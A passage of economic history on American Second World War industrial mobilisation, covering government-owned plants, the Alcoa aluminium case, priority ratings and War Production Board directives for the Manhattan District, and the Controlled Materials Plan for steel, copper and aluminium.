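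Bankers disliked government ownership. Emmet Connely, president of the Investment Bankers Association, asked businessmen to consider what would happen to the government's plants when the emergency ended. Some manufacturers shared the worry, and a few early War Department contracts included terms meant to bar the government from ever using the facilities commercially.

Moving quickly left the Corporation with poor control. After the war, its auditors found "excessive disregard of cost" and criticised it for not supervising the companies closely. The Corporation had never worked out exactly how much it had invested in each plant, and when companies handed plants back, it could not be certain that it had recovered everything it had paid for. Sponsors had little reason to be frugal, since much of the money was not theirs.

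### Changing the operator and keeping the plant

The government owned the land at Hanford as well as the plants. In early 1943 it used its war powers to take about 600 square miles and gave some 1,500 residents between 30 and 90 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. When DuPont left in 1946, the government kept the reactors and separation plants, and General Electric took over running them on 1 September.

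Because the government owned the plant, the reactors kept running when DuPont left, and most of the workforce stayed in Richland, a town the government also owned. If DuPont had owned the plant, the government would have had to buy it, seize it or persuade DuPont to keep running it. The government still had to bargain to find a successor. General Electric was reluctant and agreed only when the government promised to pay for a new nuclear laboratory near the company's headquarters in Schenectady, New York.

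Tennessee Eastman, which ran the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, wanted to return to its ordinary business after the war. In May 1947 Union Carbide, which was already running K-25 there, took over Y-12 as well. The University of Chicago ran the X-10 site until the chemical company Monsanto took over in July 1945, and Carbide replaced Monsanto in 1948. Carbide then operated all three main sites at Oak Ridge, which simplified management but left the government more dependent on one company.

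Ownership also let the government close a plant. By the end of 1946 it had shut down nearly all of Y-12's racetracks, because K-25 could now enrich uranium more cheaply. The racetracks were expensive and only a few years old. A private owner would probably have asked for compensation or for orders to keep them running.

### Who got the factories after the war

The government did not want to keep most of its plants. It had to decide which ones to hold for future wars and who should get the rest.

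By September 1944 the Army Air Forces had tentatively picked eight of the most modern aircraft factories for permanent public ownership, the New Zealand newspaper Dominion reported in *U.S. Aircraft Plants* (1944). Ford's huge bomber factory at Willow Run was not among them because the company had said it wanted to buy the plant. Thorpe's *Appendix 3.3* lists plants in Tulsa, Oklahoma City and Fort Worth that the Air Force still held in 1950.

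The other plants sold slowly. Klagsbrunn, by then the Corporation's executive vice-president, told a Senate committee during the war that he could not mark any plant for sale, since the military might need it again the next day. But a plant lost value as its workers left. The Corporation therefore negotiated conditional sales and leases for more than 70 plants and offered loans that could cover the whole price, Time reported. The Philadelphia manufacturer Edward Budd, who had made planes and munitions in a $21 million government plant, leased 77 per cent of it for five years at $649,806 a year, about 4 per cent of what that part of the plant had cost.

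By September 1947 the RFC had transferred industrial property worth about $4.6 billion to the War Assets Administration, which sold surplus goods. The agency had sold $1.6 billion of it, including $350 million on terms that let the government take the property back. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) studied the large new plants that the government had put outside the main industrial cities. Most kept operating, either under private owners who had typically paid a small fraction of the construction cost or as government-owned defence plants with private operators. These low prices may explain why the purchase options mattered less than bankers and New Dealers had expected. The option price in a lease like Packard's started from the plant's original cost, so a company could often do better by waiting for the surplus sale.

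The purchase options alarmed people who worried about big business. A Senate report found that in 1944 the 250 largest corporations already operated two thirds of the country's manufacturing plant, including $8.9 billion of usable federal plant that they had options to buy. Time noted the defence that large firms had won most war contracts because only they had the tools. That may well be true, but the same firms were also first in line for the new tools. Where officials simply sold a plant to the company already running it, public investment was likely to strengthen firms that had been strong before the war.

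### Aluminium

Until the war the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) had made all the raw aluminium produced in the United States, and the Justice Department was already suing it as a monopoly. In 1941 defence officials decided that the country needed at least 600 million more pounds of aluminium a year, and they wanted half of the new capacity to go to other companies.

Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, took over the negotiations from his staff and settled terms with Alcoa's chairman. Under his proposal Alcoa would build all the new plants and run most of them. The newcomer Reynolds Metals, which had made foil from Alcoa's metal, would operate only a sixth of the capacity. Alcoa would keep 15 per cent of the profits from the government's plants, and the government would take the rest and bear any losses. If demand fell too far, the government's plants would have to cut output by twice as much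 as Alcoa's own.

Durr objected that this probably broke antitrust law, and a Senate report called the contract far too favourable to Alcoa. Less than a tenth of the new capacity was ready at the time of Pearl Harbor, which American Affairs blames on Jones's delays. Jones's defenders could reply that nobody but Alcoa knew how to run smelters on that scale, and national aluminium capacity did eventually grow almost eightfold, to 1.84 billion pounds in 1943.

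Alcoa ran the plants under the contract but did not own them, so the government could transfer them to competitors after the war. In March 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market, but it put off the remedy until the government had disposed of its aluminium plants. Congress had already told officials, in the Surplus Property Act of 1944, to discourage monopoly when they sold war property. The government ended Alcoa's leases and in 1946 leased or sold most of the plants to Reynolds and to the industrialist Henry Kaiser, who had not made aluminium before.

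Alcoa held patents on the process used at the government's big refinery at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, which turned ore into the alumina that smelters need. A buyer would therefore have needed a license from Alcoa to run the refinery as designed. In January 1946, under pressure from the government, Alcoa agreed to license the patents without charge, and Reynolds took over the refinery.

By 1950 Alcoa had about half of American smelting capacity, Reynolds about 31 per cent and Kaiser about 18 per cent. Judge John Knox, who decided the remedy that year, refused to break Alcoa up, largely because it now had two real competitors. Competition was still limited, since three companies made all the metal and their prices tended to move together. But the government had ended Alcoa's half-century monopoly without taking any of its factories. It could do so only because it had owned so much of the industry's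 new capacity and was willing to pass over Alcoa, the tenant that knew the plants best.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress did not let companies buy the bomb plants the way they bought steel mills. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made the Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of all plants that produced bomb material in significant amounts, and of the material itself. The Commission took over the Manhattan District's property at the start of 1947. The Act also barred companies from patenting inventions that were useful only for atomic weapons.

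The Act let the Commission hire companies to produce bomb material in Commission-owned plants, so General Electric and Carbide could carry on under their contracts. It barred contractors from subcontracting without permission and required them to accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's safety and security rules. In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence, mainly to encourage electricity generation, but the government kept ownership of the weapons plants and private companies continued to run them.

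## Priority ratings and mandatory orders

The government owned K-25 and Hanford, but it had to buy the pumps, valves and instruments for them from private factories. Those factories were also making parts for ships, aircraft and synthetic rubber plants, and they could not serve every customer at once. On 28 June 1940 Congress let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of orders from private customers. Congress extended this power three times, the last in the Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942. The WPB used it to decide which customers a factory served first.

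The basic tool was the priority rating. A manufacturer had to accept an order that carried one and fill it ahead of orders with lower ratings or none. The customer still chose the manufacturer and paid for the goods.

### How a rating passed down the supply chain

The Manhattan District's 1947 history of its priorities programme contains the instructions that its officers followed from August 1943. If the District hired a company to make pumps for Oak Ridge, for example, an officer filled in a certificate with the District's rating and a definite delivery date. A company official signed it and the officer countersigned. If the contract was secret, the officer wrote "Special" instead of describing the goods.

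The pump maker then ordered castings from a foundry and copied a standard statement, with the same rating, onto its purchase order. The foundry had to give the order the same precedence as one directly from the Army, and could pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

The pump maker could pass the rating on to its suppliers only for materials that would physically go into the pumps, or that it needed to keep its stocks at the lowest workable level. To get a new lathe, it needed a separate certificate, which the WPB had to approve if the certificate was worth more than $500 and the company was going to own the machine.

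One officer's signature could change the order of work at a foundry that had never dealt with the Army. This saved time because nobody in Washington had to approve each purchase. It also let every contractor with a high rating place more high-rated orders.

### Priorities inflation

A rating helps a customer only if other customers have lower ones. The first scheme had three letters, A, B and C, each divided into ten numbered grades, and a factory had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders and so on. But an official who rated a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it finished late, and a prime contractor had the same reason to rate all its subcontracts A-1. Landon-Lane and Rockoff write that A-1 soon became merely a "hunting license" for materials.

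In November 1941, orders rated A-1 to A-10 took 97.5 per cent of the copper that officials were allocating, according to the Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942). At that rate, they would take 1,708,000 of the 1,752,000 tons that the country expected to have in 1942, leaving 44,000 tons for everyone else, less than a twentieth of what the country had used in 1940. Besides weapons, officials had given A ratings to machine tools and goods needed for civilian health, because those orders could not get copper without them.

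Officials responded by splitting A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, in November 1941, and later adding AA and AAA ratings above those. The new grades could lose their meaning too. When Groves asked for the right to use AA-2 ratings, Brigadier General Theron Weaver, who handled priorities for the Army's supply command, replied in February 1943 that AA-2 was now the same as AA-1. He assumed that Groves had meant a lower grade called AA-2X.

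Adding a grade helps only until that grade has too many orders as well. If a factory can make 100 valves a month and has AA-1 orders for 120, it cannot use the ratings to decide which 20 to delay. When ratings were equal, the earlier order came first, which favoured customers who could plan ahead. The War Production Board found that this worked badly for tyres. The Army could predict from its records how many replacement tyres it would need and order them very early. A company building new Army trucks could not order tyres until it knew the size of its contract, so its orders went to the back of the queue, although the Army needed the trucks just as urgently. In 1944 the WPB stopped using ratings for these tyres and set aside fixed shares of each factory's capacity for different users.

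In 1942 Nelson let the Army and Navy place orders without his approval. This made the problem harder to fix, because the WPB could rank orders but had little control over how many there were. Landon-Lane and Rockoff regard the right to approve orders as the crucial tool for controlling production, and think Nelson regained it only partly and with difficulty.

That year the WPB tried to take some of the rating power back from contractors. Under its Production Requirements Plan, manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks, and the WPB decided how much material each could buy and with what rating. The plan disappointed its supporters because the WPB had too few staff to run it and some of its own officials opposed it. In 1943 a simpler system of rationing steel, copper and aluminium replaced it. The list of ratings eventually stopped growing, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute to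 the abundance of raw materials later in the war.

From February 1943 the WPB also "froze" the production schedules of certain critical products for set periods. No rating could override a frozen schedule, and only the WPB could change it. This protected factories from constant interruption, but a customer with a top rating might still have to ask the WPB for help.

### Orders to stop production

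A priority rating determines which orders a factory fills first, but it does not ban any product. The WPB therefore also issued limitation orders, which restricted or banned a type of product throughout an industry. The most drastic of these ended car production in February 1942.

Such an order was much easier to apply than a rating, because officials did not have to judge whether one customer mattered more than another and could easily see whether a car factory was still making cars. But the ban did not tell the carmakers what to produce instead, so they needed war contracts. The Office of Production Management had argued that factories making inessential goods had to convert, partly so that they could stay in business.

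Other limitation orders covered office machines, building work and industrial trucks, and they also applied to the Manhattan District. Its officers could not normally use the District's priority rating to extend a contractor's private factory, so the contractor had to apply to the WPB. A list of prohibited building materials applied to both contractors and the government. District offices had to requisition their typewriters from headquarters.

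The WPB loosened these controls during 1944, letting some factories return to making civilian goods when their war contracts ended. Then the fighting in Germany proved harder than the Allies had expected, and on 7 December the WPB capped civilian production, with few exceptions, at the level it had authorised for that quarter.

Companies could appeal an order that caused them unreasonable hardship, and the WPB exempted small firms and small orders from many of the detailed rules. Its compliance staff looked for violations, and its compliance commissioners held hearings when a company faced a penalty. Under the later system for rationing metals, cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The threat of prison was probably the stronger deterrent, since the fine was small compared with a contract worth millions. Manufacturers also had a practical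 reason to obey, since they depended on the WPB for their materials.

### Why the bomb project had an ordinary rating

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt approved a report recommending the highest priority for the most promising bomb plants once their designs were far enough along. But on 23 July the project received an AA-3 rating, the same as other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programmes such as aircraft, landing craft, rubber and high-octane petrol, and did not allow them for construction.

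The District's officers also saw an advantage in AA-3. A supplier who received an AA-3 order had no reason to think it was for anything unusual, while a AAA rating on every order would have attracted attention all over the country. The officers wanted an ordinary rating for most purchases and a much higher one for the few that could not wait.

On 19 September 1942, two days after Groves took over, Nelson wrote to him in support of letting the district engineer give a AAA rating, the highest, to any item the engineer thought he could not otherwise get in time. The Army gave the district engineer this power on 26 September. According to the Manhattan District, no other agency had it.

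| Date | Rating on all the District's orders | Higher ratings it could give to single items |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 1942 | AA-3 | None |
| 26 September 1942 | AA-3 | AAA |
| 12 February 1943 | AA-3 | AAA, AA-1 and AA-2X |
| 22 March 1943 | AA-2X | AAA and AA-1 |
| 1 July 1944 | AA-1 | AAA |

The WPB normally asked for a detailed reason before allowing a AAA rating, but the District could not explain what the goods were for. The two sides agreed that only the District's liaison officer in Washington, Lieutenant Colonel A. C. Johnson, would authorise AAA ratings. He had to report each one in writing within 24 hours, with the facts that justified it, and the Army's supply staff checked his reports the same way as ordinary requests. The WPB gave up its right to refuse a rating in advance but could still see whether the District was using too many.

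The District also limited its own requests for priority ratings. In October 1942 Colonel Marshall, then district engineer, told his area engineers to request the lowest rating that would work, to give an honest delivery date rather than "as soon as possible", and to name the orders that would suffer. If only a bolt was late, they were not to request a higher rating for the whole engine.

Between October 1942 and March 1946 the District issued AAA certificates worth more than $77 million. Its history gives the average as about $2.2 million a month, but $77 million over those 42 months is about $1.8 million a month. The higher figure fits the 35 months up to Japan's surrender in August 1945, so the District probably issued very few certificates after that. The total is about 3.5 per cent of the project's $2.2 billion cost, although much of that money went on wages and building work that never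 needed a rating.

The District was still the country's largest user of AAA ratings. From October 1944 to February 1945 it issued $9 million of them, or 41 per cent of the national total. The rest of the Army issued $5 million, and all other agencies together $8 million.

The modest public rating caused problems for the District. In January 1944 Robert Patterson, then Under Secretary of War, complained to Nelson that publicity for landing craft and high-octane petrol had begun to delay the District's work. He reminded Nelson that in December 1942 Roosevelt had repeated his order for the highest priority. The following winter, when natural gas ran short in the Midwest, the WPB graded factories by importance to decide whose supply to cut first. It had graded seven of the District's suppliers without considering their work for the project. After the District arranged urgent inspections, six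 of the seven moved into the two protected classes.

### The General Electric order

On 7 February 1943 Groves wrote to Weaver about roughly $5 million of equipment that the District wanted from General Electric. More than 80 per cent of the orders at the five plants involved already had AA-1 ratings. General Electric could not even schedule the District's order at a rating of AA-3.

Suppose the plants had ten months of work on their books, eight of them for AA-1 orders. An AA-3 order would have waited at least eight months, and longer if new AA-1 orders arrived, because each would have gone ahead of it. With an AA-1 rating, the order would still have waited behind older AA-1 orders that needed the same machines, but later AA-1 orders could not have overtaken it. With a AAA rating, it would have gone ahead of everything and delayed the aircraft, ships and other programmes that the Joint Chiefs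 had put first.

Groves thought AA-1 was the right rating for this order, but the Army had authorised him to use AAA and had explicitly withheld AA-1, because the Joint Chiefs did not allow that rating for construction. He therefore had to use AAA for a large part of the order. The rule meant to protect the favoured programmes from construction projects was now hurting them, and Groves expected at least $20 million of further orders to raise the same problem in the next three or four months.

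Five days later, Weaver agreed that the District could assign AA-1 and AA-2X ratings to single items, so it no longer had to choose between a rating that was too weak and one that was too strong. He told Groves not to use AAA where AA-1 would do, or AA-1 where AA-2X would do, and asked for daily copies of all certificates.

### Directives to named companies

When even a AAA rating was not enough, or when the WPB had frozen a factory's schedule, the District could ask the WPB for a directive, a written instruction telling one manufacturer what to make, for whom and by when.

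On 20 October 1944 the WPB sent a teletype directive ordering the Imperial Brass Company of Chicago to make 11,900 brass cocks, a kind of valve, for Kellex, the designer of K-25. The directive set delivery dates for each type, from late October to February, and required Imperial to meet them regardless of all ratings and other WPB orders. The only exception was the District's existing orders, which Imperial had to fill at the same time.

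The directive also stated that Imperial could not pass the instruction on to its suppliers. A rating moved down the supply chain from one purchase order to the next, but a directive applied only to the company that received it. If Imperial lacked brass, it or the District had to solve that problem separately. Only WPB officials could issue new directives, which kept this most powerful instrument from spreading as the A-1 rating had.

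The dates in a directive could come from the manufacturer. In October 1944, after the WPB, the Army and the District had met with the Weston Electrical Instrument Corporation, the WPB ordered the company in writing to meet the dates it had given at those meetings. The WPB also tried to limit the damage to other customers. In January 1945 it told the Automatic Transportation Company to send Oak Ridge one industrial truck that had been scheduled for a West Virginia paper company in February. The paper company got the District's place in the March schedule, a delay of about a month.

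The District benefited more from directives than any other wartime programme. The WPB's steel division alone issued about 1,200 of its highest directives solely for the District. In April 1943 Johnson's office opened a branch next door to the WPB division that handled special ratings, and that division usually approved the District's requests within hours. From May 1944, if Groves or Johnson signed a request as an emergency, the Army's representatives at the WPB had 24 hours to get it approved. If they failed, they had to appeal at once and try to win the appeal within another 24 hours.

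In September 1944 the WPB also directed the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that supplied Hanford's electricity, to serve Hanford before any other customer if power ran short, regardless of its contracts, but no such emergency occurred.

### When every order was urgent

The District could also cause priorities inflation by itself. Thordarson Electric of Chicago made better filters and transformers than any other American company, and almost every part of the bomb project bought from it. By the spring of 1944, Thordarson had more than 100 AAA orders from the District's contractors. Each contractor and area officer told the company that their own job was the most important in the war. The WPB division that supervised Thordarson did not know about these ratings because the District had issued them without involving it.

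Because all of these orders had a AAA rating, Thordarson could no longer use the ratings to decide which to fill first. Johnson's office had to choose between the District's own projects, and for about a year the District scheduled nearly everything the factory made. It occasionally allowed work for another customer.

The District did this with less confusion at Leeds and Northrup, an instrument maker in Philadelphia. It asked the company to assign one of its senior officials, E. B. Estabrook. After a security check, he became the District's representative in the plant, where he coordinated schedules, ratings and labour from June 1944. The company had more than $100,000 of AAA orders a month for over two years. Estabrook already understood the products and the workshops, which an Army officer would have had to learn.

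In the summer of 1944 the District stationed a representative at Duriron, an Ohio valve maker, and reserved about 95 per cent of the company's capacity for machining alloy steel. He helped the company find materials and workers and keep its men out of the draft. Duriron also made parts for producing high-octane petrol, ammunition chemicals and tyre cord, so the District had to settle conflicting demands in meetings with the WPB and the armed services.

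WPB directives did not always fix production delays. Allis-Chalmers ran the government-owned Hawley plant in Wisconsin, which made both electrical reactors (coils unrelated to nuclear reactors) and blowers for K-25. When production fell badly behind, the WPB froze the schedules for both products, and in April 1944 nearly $10 million of the District's orders received AAA ratings. By July it was clear that the company would still be late, so the WPB issued an overriding directive, but output remained too low.

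Late that month the company met officials from the District, the WPB, the Navy and the Maritime Commission in Milwaukee. They concluded that the Hawley plant needed about 300 more machinists. The plant was already working only on the District's blowers, so giving the order a higher priority could not help. On 4 August the WPB directed the company to transfer the machinists from its main plant, where they were working for other customers. The new schedule ran until March 1945.

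The WPB had spent months giving precedence to an order whose real problem was a shortage of skilled workers. Its report for 1944 describes a similar change across war production, which by the second quarter was limited more by labour and certain parts than by metal. A directive could still help at Allis-Chalmers only because the company had machinists elsewhere whom it could move.

It is hard to know how much this delayed other war work. Patterson assured Nelson in January 1944 that the District's needs were not large enough to interfere seriously with other programmes. But the Manhattan District's history records that the WPB and the Army's production staff constantly complained about disruption. It blames the project's contractors and scientists, who knew they were working on the country's most important job and expected to get whatever they asked for, so they ordered late, and the late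 orders needed high ratings. The District told its officers to order earlier and screened every request twice. It left no estimate of how many tanks or ships were delayed.

### The search for used machine tools

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, had their own ranking system. The armed forces received 75 per cent of production, and the Munitions Board ranked each programme's urgency. The District had a rank of 1 from March 1943, and after June it no longer needed the WPB's approval for each purchase. Even so, it often could not get new tools soon enough without a directive to take them from someone else.

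Johnson's office therefore looked for used tools. It bought, leased or took them over from the Army, the Navy, the Defense Plant Corporation and other agencies, including 17 from England. During the project, the District obtained about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones. It claimed to have found at least a dozen used tools for every request it made to the WPB to speed up delivery of a new one. If so, it made at most about 330 such requests.

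Early in 1944 the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, needed 70 machine tools almost at once, but manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The project's officers then learned that the Navy was cancelling its aircraft contracts with the Brewster company on Long Island, which had hundreds of tools. They stationed an officer in the factory to stop anyone else from removing the ones they wanted, and kept Army trucks waiting outside while they negotiated with the Navy. They got all 70 by compromising on some tools and helping other claimants find what they needed. These tools and others later transferred from Brewster to Oak Ridge were worth $600,000 in total.

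The same office once filled an order for 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by calling warehouses and shops around the country and buying two, three or four pieces at a time. Another time, with the Russians' agreement, it took a machine that was about to go to the Soviet Union and replaced it before the Russians had arranged the shipping. These methods took far more of the officers' time than a AAA certificate did, but they used goods that already existed, so no factory had to put off another customer's order to make new ones.

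## The allocation of steel, copper and aluminium

Officers could find 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by calling warehouses, but the war economy used about 15 million tons of carbon steel every three months. Priority ratings could not help when the top-rated orders required more steel than the mills could make. In 1942 the WPB's economists concluded that the entire war programme required more than the country could produce.

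### The feasibility dispute

In February 1942 Nelson set up a Planning Committee with no operating duties, so that its members could look for problems several months ahead. Its chairman was Robert Nathan, and its head of research was Simon Kuznets, known for his work measuring national income. Both were economists. The debates that followed appear in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946).

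The committee compared the cost of the programme with national income and the supply of labour and raw materials. At its first meeting, Nathan reported that the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. But the services and the shipbuilders had already scheduled $47 billion for 1942, up from $35 billion two months earlier. Nelson decided to aim for the higher figure anyway.

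By October the objectives for 1943 had reached $97 billion, including work left over from 1942, and Kuznets put the country's capacity at $75 billion. He blamed the way officials had set the objectives, since each buying agency worked out its own needs without considering the others and nobody was responsible for the total. Stacy May, who ran the WPB's statistics, also reported a 26 per cent shortage of copper and a 14 per cent shortage of aluminium.

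Setting production targets too high can reduce output. If there is enough steel for 75 ships and the shipyards start 97, steel sits in unfinished hulls, and the yards may complete fewer than 75 ships by the end of the year. Nelson warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that excessive objectives would also lead to too many new factories. Fred Searls, a member of the committee, thought that unnecessary construction was already the biggest waste of resources in the war effort.

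Kuznets assumed that nobody would reduce the $49 billion for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies, so his cut would have reduced everything else, including much of the equipment for the ground army, from $48 billion to $26 billion. The committee thought the army should be smaller in any case, because there were too few ships to carry several million soldiers overseas and keep them supplied.

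Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who commanded the Army's supply organisation, objected, arguing among other things that the Army would have to recalculate its whole supply programme. But he conceded that the objectives for 1942 would probably be met about three months late. Kuznets saw that this allowed a compromise, in which the services could keep their objectives on paper while the WPB scheduled production as if everything would arrive three months late. He expected this to meet less resistance and to work just as well.

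On 13 October the WPB resolved that the programme "cannot be achieved" and asked the Joint Chiefs to review it. Six days later Nelson proposed to them moving some deliveries into 1944, and Nathan soon had reason to hope they would agree.

Actual output in 1943 gives Kuznets some support. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the WPB later valued that year's munitions, war construction and new facilities at $79.8 billion. That is much closer to his $75 billion than to $97 billion. The comparison is imperfect, because the same series gives $66.1 billion for 1942, far above the $40 billion the committee had thought possible. Either the committee was much too pessimistic that February or the two sets of figures measure different things.

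### Why the Production Requirements Plan failed

Even with a smaller total, the WPB would still have to get the right metal to the right factory. It was already trying to do this through the Production Requirements Plan, which it had adopted for the third quarter of 1942 because there was no time to prepare anything else.

Besides having too few staff, the WPB dealt with factories one at a time, using each company's own reports, which made it hard to coordinate related factories. Suppose it gave a tank builder enough steel for 100 tanks and the firm that made the tracks enough for 60 sets. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, but 40 tanks would have no tracks. The prime contractor knew how many tracks it needed, but officials in Washington saw only two separate forms, so they could not tell whether a subcontractor was making too few parts or too many.

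The forms also took so long to process that their figures for stocks were out of date by the time anyone used them. The outdated figures were a problem because companies had been hoarding. A study for the Planning Committee found that since 1939 stocks had grown faster than sales could justify. One reason was that the armed services lent money to their contractors, who spent some of it on materials they did not yet need.

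In September 1942 the committee recommended allocating metal by finished product. The Army, for example, would receive metal for its tanks and give it to the tank builders, who would pass some on to the firms making tracks and engines. Charles Hitch, who worked for the committee, argued that this would tie the supply of metal to production schedules and encourage companies to save it. A contractor with a limited amount of steel would have little reason to waste it on parts it could not use.

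Thomas Blaisdell, another member, supported the change but worried that the services might hand out more metal than they had received, or might describe their needs so vaguely that the WPB lost control of what they were making. Nathan thought well-written rules could prevent both.

### How an allotment reached the mill

The WPB announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942. Its main designer was Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had moved to the WPB from the Munitions Board. Nelson dismissed him in February 1943, before the plan started, amid a struggle between civilian and military officials.

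The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) set out the rules for allocating steel, copper and aluminium. Other materials stayed under the priority system. A cargo ship for the Maritime Commission, the agency that bought merchant ships, shows how the rules worked.

The shipyard first drew up a bill of materials, a list of the metal that one ship needed, including what would end up as scrap. The Commission could also ask for the lead time, the number of months between the mill's delivery of the metal and the completion of the ship. If a ship was due in November and the yard needed its steel plate five months earlier, the Commission had to request steel for delivery in June.

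The Commission was a claimant agency, meaning it could ask the WPB for a share of the metal. It added up the needs of all its ships and sent the WPB the total. The first seven claimant agencies included the Army, the Navy, the office that supplied allies under Lend-Lease and an office that represented civilians. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, including separate agencies for farming, housing, rubber and petroleum.

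A WPB committee with a representative from every claimant agency compared the requests with the expected supply. Its chairman then decided how much each agency would get. If the Maritime Commission received less than it had asked for, it had to cut its own programme to fit and choose which ships to delay.

The Commission then divided its metal among its shipyards, giving each an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket for a stated amount of metal in a stated period. The yard put the number on its order to the steel mill and passed part of its allotment to any subcontractor that needed steel. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the WPB, which could then check how much metal had actually moved.

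Landon-Lane and Rockoff see the plan as a retreat from central planning, although historians have often described it as the opposite. The WPB now controlled three metals instead of a long list of materials that had included many chemicals. It also let the agencies and their contractors decide how much each company received. The WPB could therefore benefit from knowledge it lacked, such as how many tracks a tank builder needed.

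Even so, the plan took eight months to become compulsory. It began as a trial in April 1943 and became mandatory that July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the plan were almost entirely about hiring. Few people had experience of controlling materials, and many of those who did were unwilling to work full time in Washington.

### Class A and Class B products

Passing metal down from the shipyard works well for a hull, which the yard builds for one customer, but badly for an electric motor. A motor company might sell the same model to shipyards, mines and bakeries, and collecting a small allotment of copper from each of them would be impractical.

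The plan therefore put goods into two classes. Makers of Class A products, such as hulls, tanks and shells, got their metal from the customer's allotment. Makers of Class B products applied directly to the WPB, with a separate application for each type of product. Products on an official list were in Class B, and all other products made from the controlled metals were in Class A. The WPB's December 1942 list, also titled *Controlled Materials Plan*, included motors, pumps, bearings, transformers, batteries, lawn mowers and glue pots.

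The shipyard's bill of materials listed the steel in the hull by weight. For an important Class B product, such as a motor, it listed only the number needed. The motor company asked the WPB for the copper to make the motors. If the shipyard had also requested that copper, the WPB would have counted the same metal twice.

The two classes could still compete for capacity, because the same factory could make both. According to Manhattan District records, Allis-Chalmers complained in July 1943 and again in March 1944 that its Class B products for other customers were interfering with its Class A work for the District. An allotment gave the company the right to buy metal but did not determine which product its machinists should make first, so the WPB had to intervene with frozen schedules and ratings.

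The U.S. Naval Institute described the same problem with valves. Even if the Navy's escort ships and the synthetic rubber plants had good schedules and enough metal, their orders could conflict at the one factory that made valves for both. The WPB still needed priority ratings to decide whose valves came first.

### Carbon steel in the fourth quarter of 1943

For the last three months of 1943, the claimant agencies asked for 19.599 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 per cent more than the 15.376 million the WPB expected the mills to produce. Agencies knew that the WPB would cut their requests, so they asked for more than they needed.

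In August 1942 the Maritime Commission claimed that it would miss its 1943 shipbuilding target if it received only 368,800 tons of steel plate for September. The Planning Committee's staff calculated that 400,000 tons a month should be enough for the whole programme. The yards could use plate they had stockpiled, and the Commission could reduce its allowance of 75 tons of waste for each standard cargo ship, which was far more than the yards wasted.

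The WPB allotted 16.898 million tons of steel, 2.7 million less than the agencies had requested but 9.9 per cent more than it expected the mills to make. It seems to have over-allotted on purpose, to keep the mills working at full capacity. The agencies passed on only 15.890 million tons to their prime contractors, about 94 per cent of their allotment. If the WPB had allotted only the expected supply and the agencies had passed on the same share, more than 900,000 tons of steel would have had no buyer.

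| Metal | Expected supply | Requested | Allotted | Passed on to prime contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.376 | 19.599 | 16.898 | 15.890 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.409 | 2.944 | 2.607 | 2.417 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345.0 | 450.4 | 363.8 | 331.0 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782.5 | 803.4 | 728.0 | 685.7 |

Landon-Lane and Rockoff give these figures from the WPB's reports. In their own table, the carbon steel allotment is slightly lower, at 16.699 million tons, which would still be 8.6 per cent above the expected supply.

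Some agencies found ways around the limits. The office in Dayton, Ohio, that divided aluminium among aircraft factories kept what one history of the controls called a "double set of books". It overstated its need for certain aluminium shapes and received less than it had claimed. The rules then required it to cut its aircraft schedule, but it did not do so for about two quarters. By then national aluminium output had passed its peak.

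### Treasury silver and the District's allotments

The Manhattan District faced the copper shortage before the plan existed. It borrowed silver for the magnet coils at Oak Ridge because taking copper would have seriously disrupted other programmes, especially shell production. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury had a great deal of it in storage.

The District's Washington office first estimated that it would need 6,000 tons of silver. As the plant grew, the figure rose to about 14,700 tons, worth about $250 million. The Under Secretary of the Treasury approved the loan after the War Department promised to guard the metal at all times. A few other war plants had also borrowed silver, in very small amounts.

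Borrowing silver saved less than 1 per cent of the copper supply that officials had expected for 1942. The District still had to borrow the silver because copper was so scarce that any large new user had to take it from another war programme. The Treasury's silver was idle, so borrowing it did not delay the production of shells.

The Manhattan District forecast its needs poorly under the Controlled Materials Plan because its engineers were designing, buying and building at the same time. A design change in the middle of a quarter could alter how much steel or copper they needed. The District often asked for emergency allotments of one metal and returned a surplus of another at the end of the quarter. Even so, it reports that it always got the allotments it needed. Getting them became much easier in May 1944, when the WPB gave construction projects blanket allotments and dropped the detailed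 accounting.

### Did the plan raise output?

For decades most historians gave the plan much of the credit for America's war production. In *The Struggle for Survival* (1951), Eliot Janeway wrote that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He pointed out that munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. The Army's official historian, R. Elberton Smith, compared the plan's launch to D-Day. Hugh Rockoff, one of the two economists who later challenged this view, had accepted it in a 1984 book.

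Janeway compared whole years, but the plan became compulsory halfway through 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the WPB's monthly index of munitions production and found that output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak by July 1943. Kuznets's quarterly estimates of war output, which allow for the inefficiency of new munitions factories, rose by only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. Most of the increase Janeway cited happened before the plan could have caused it.

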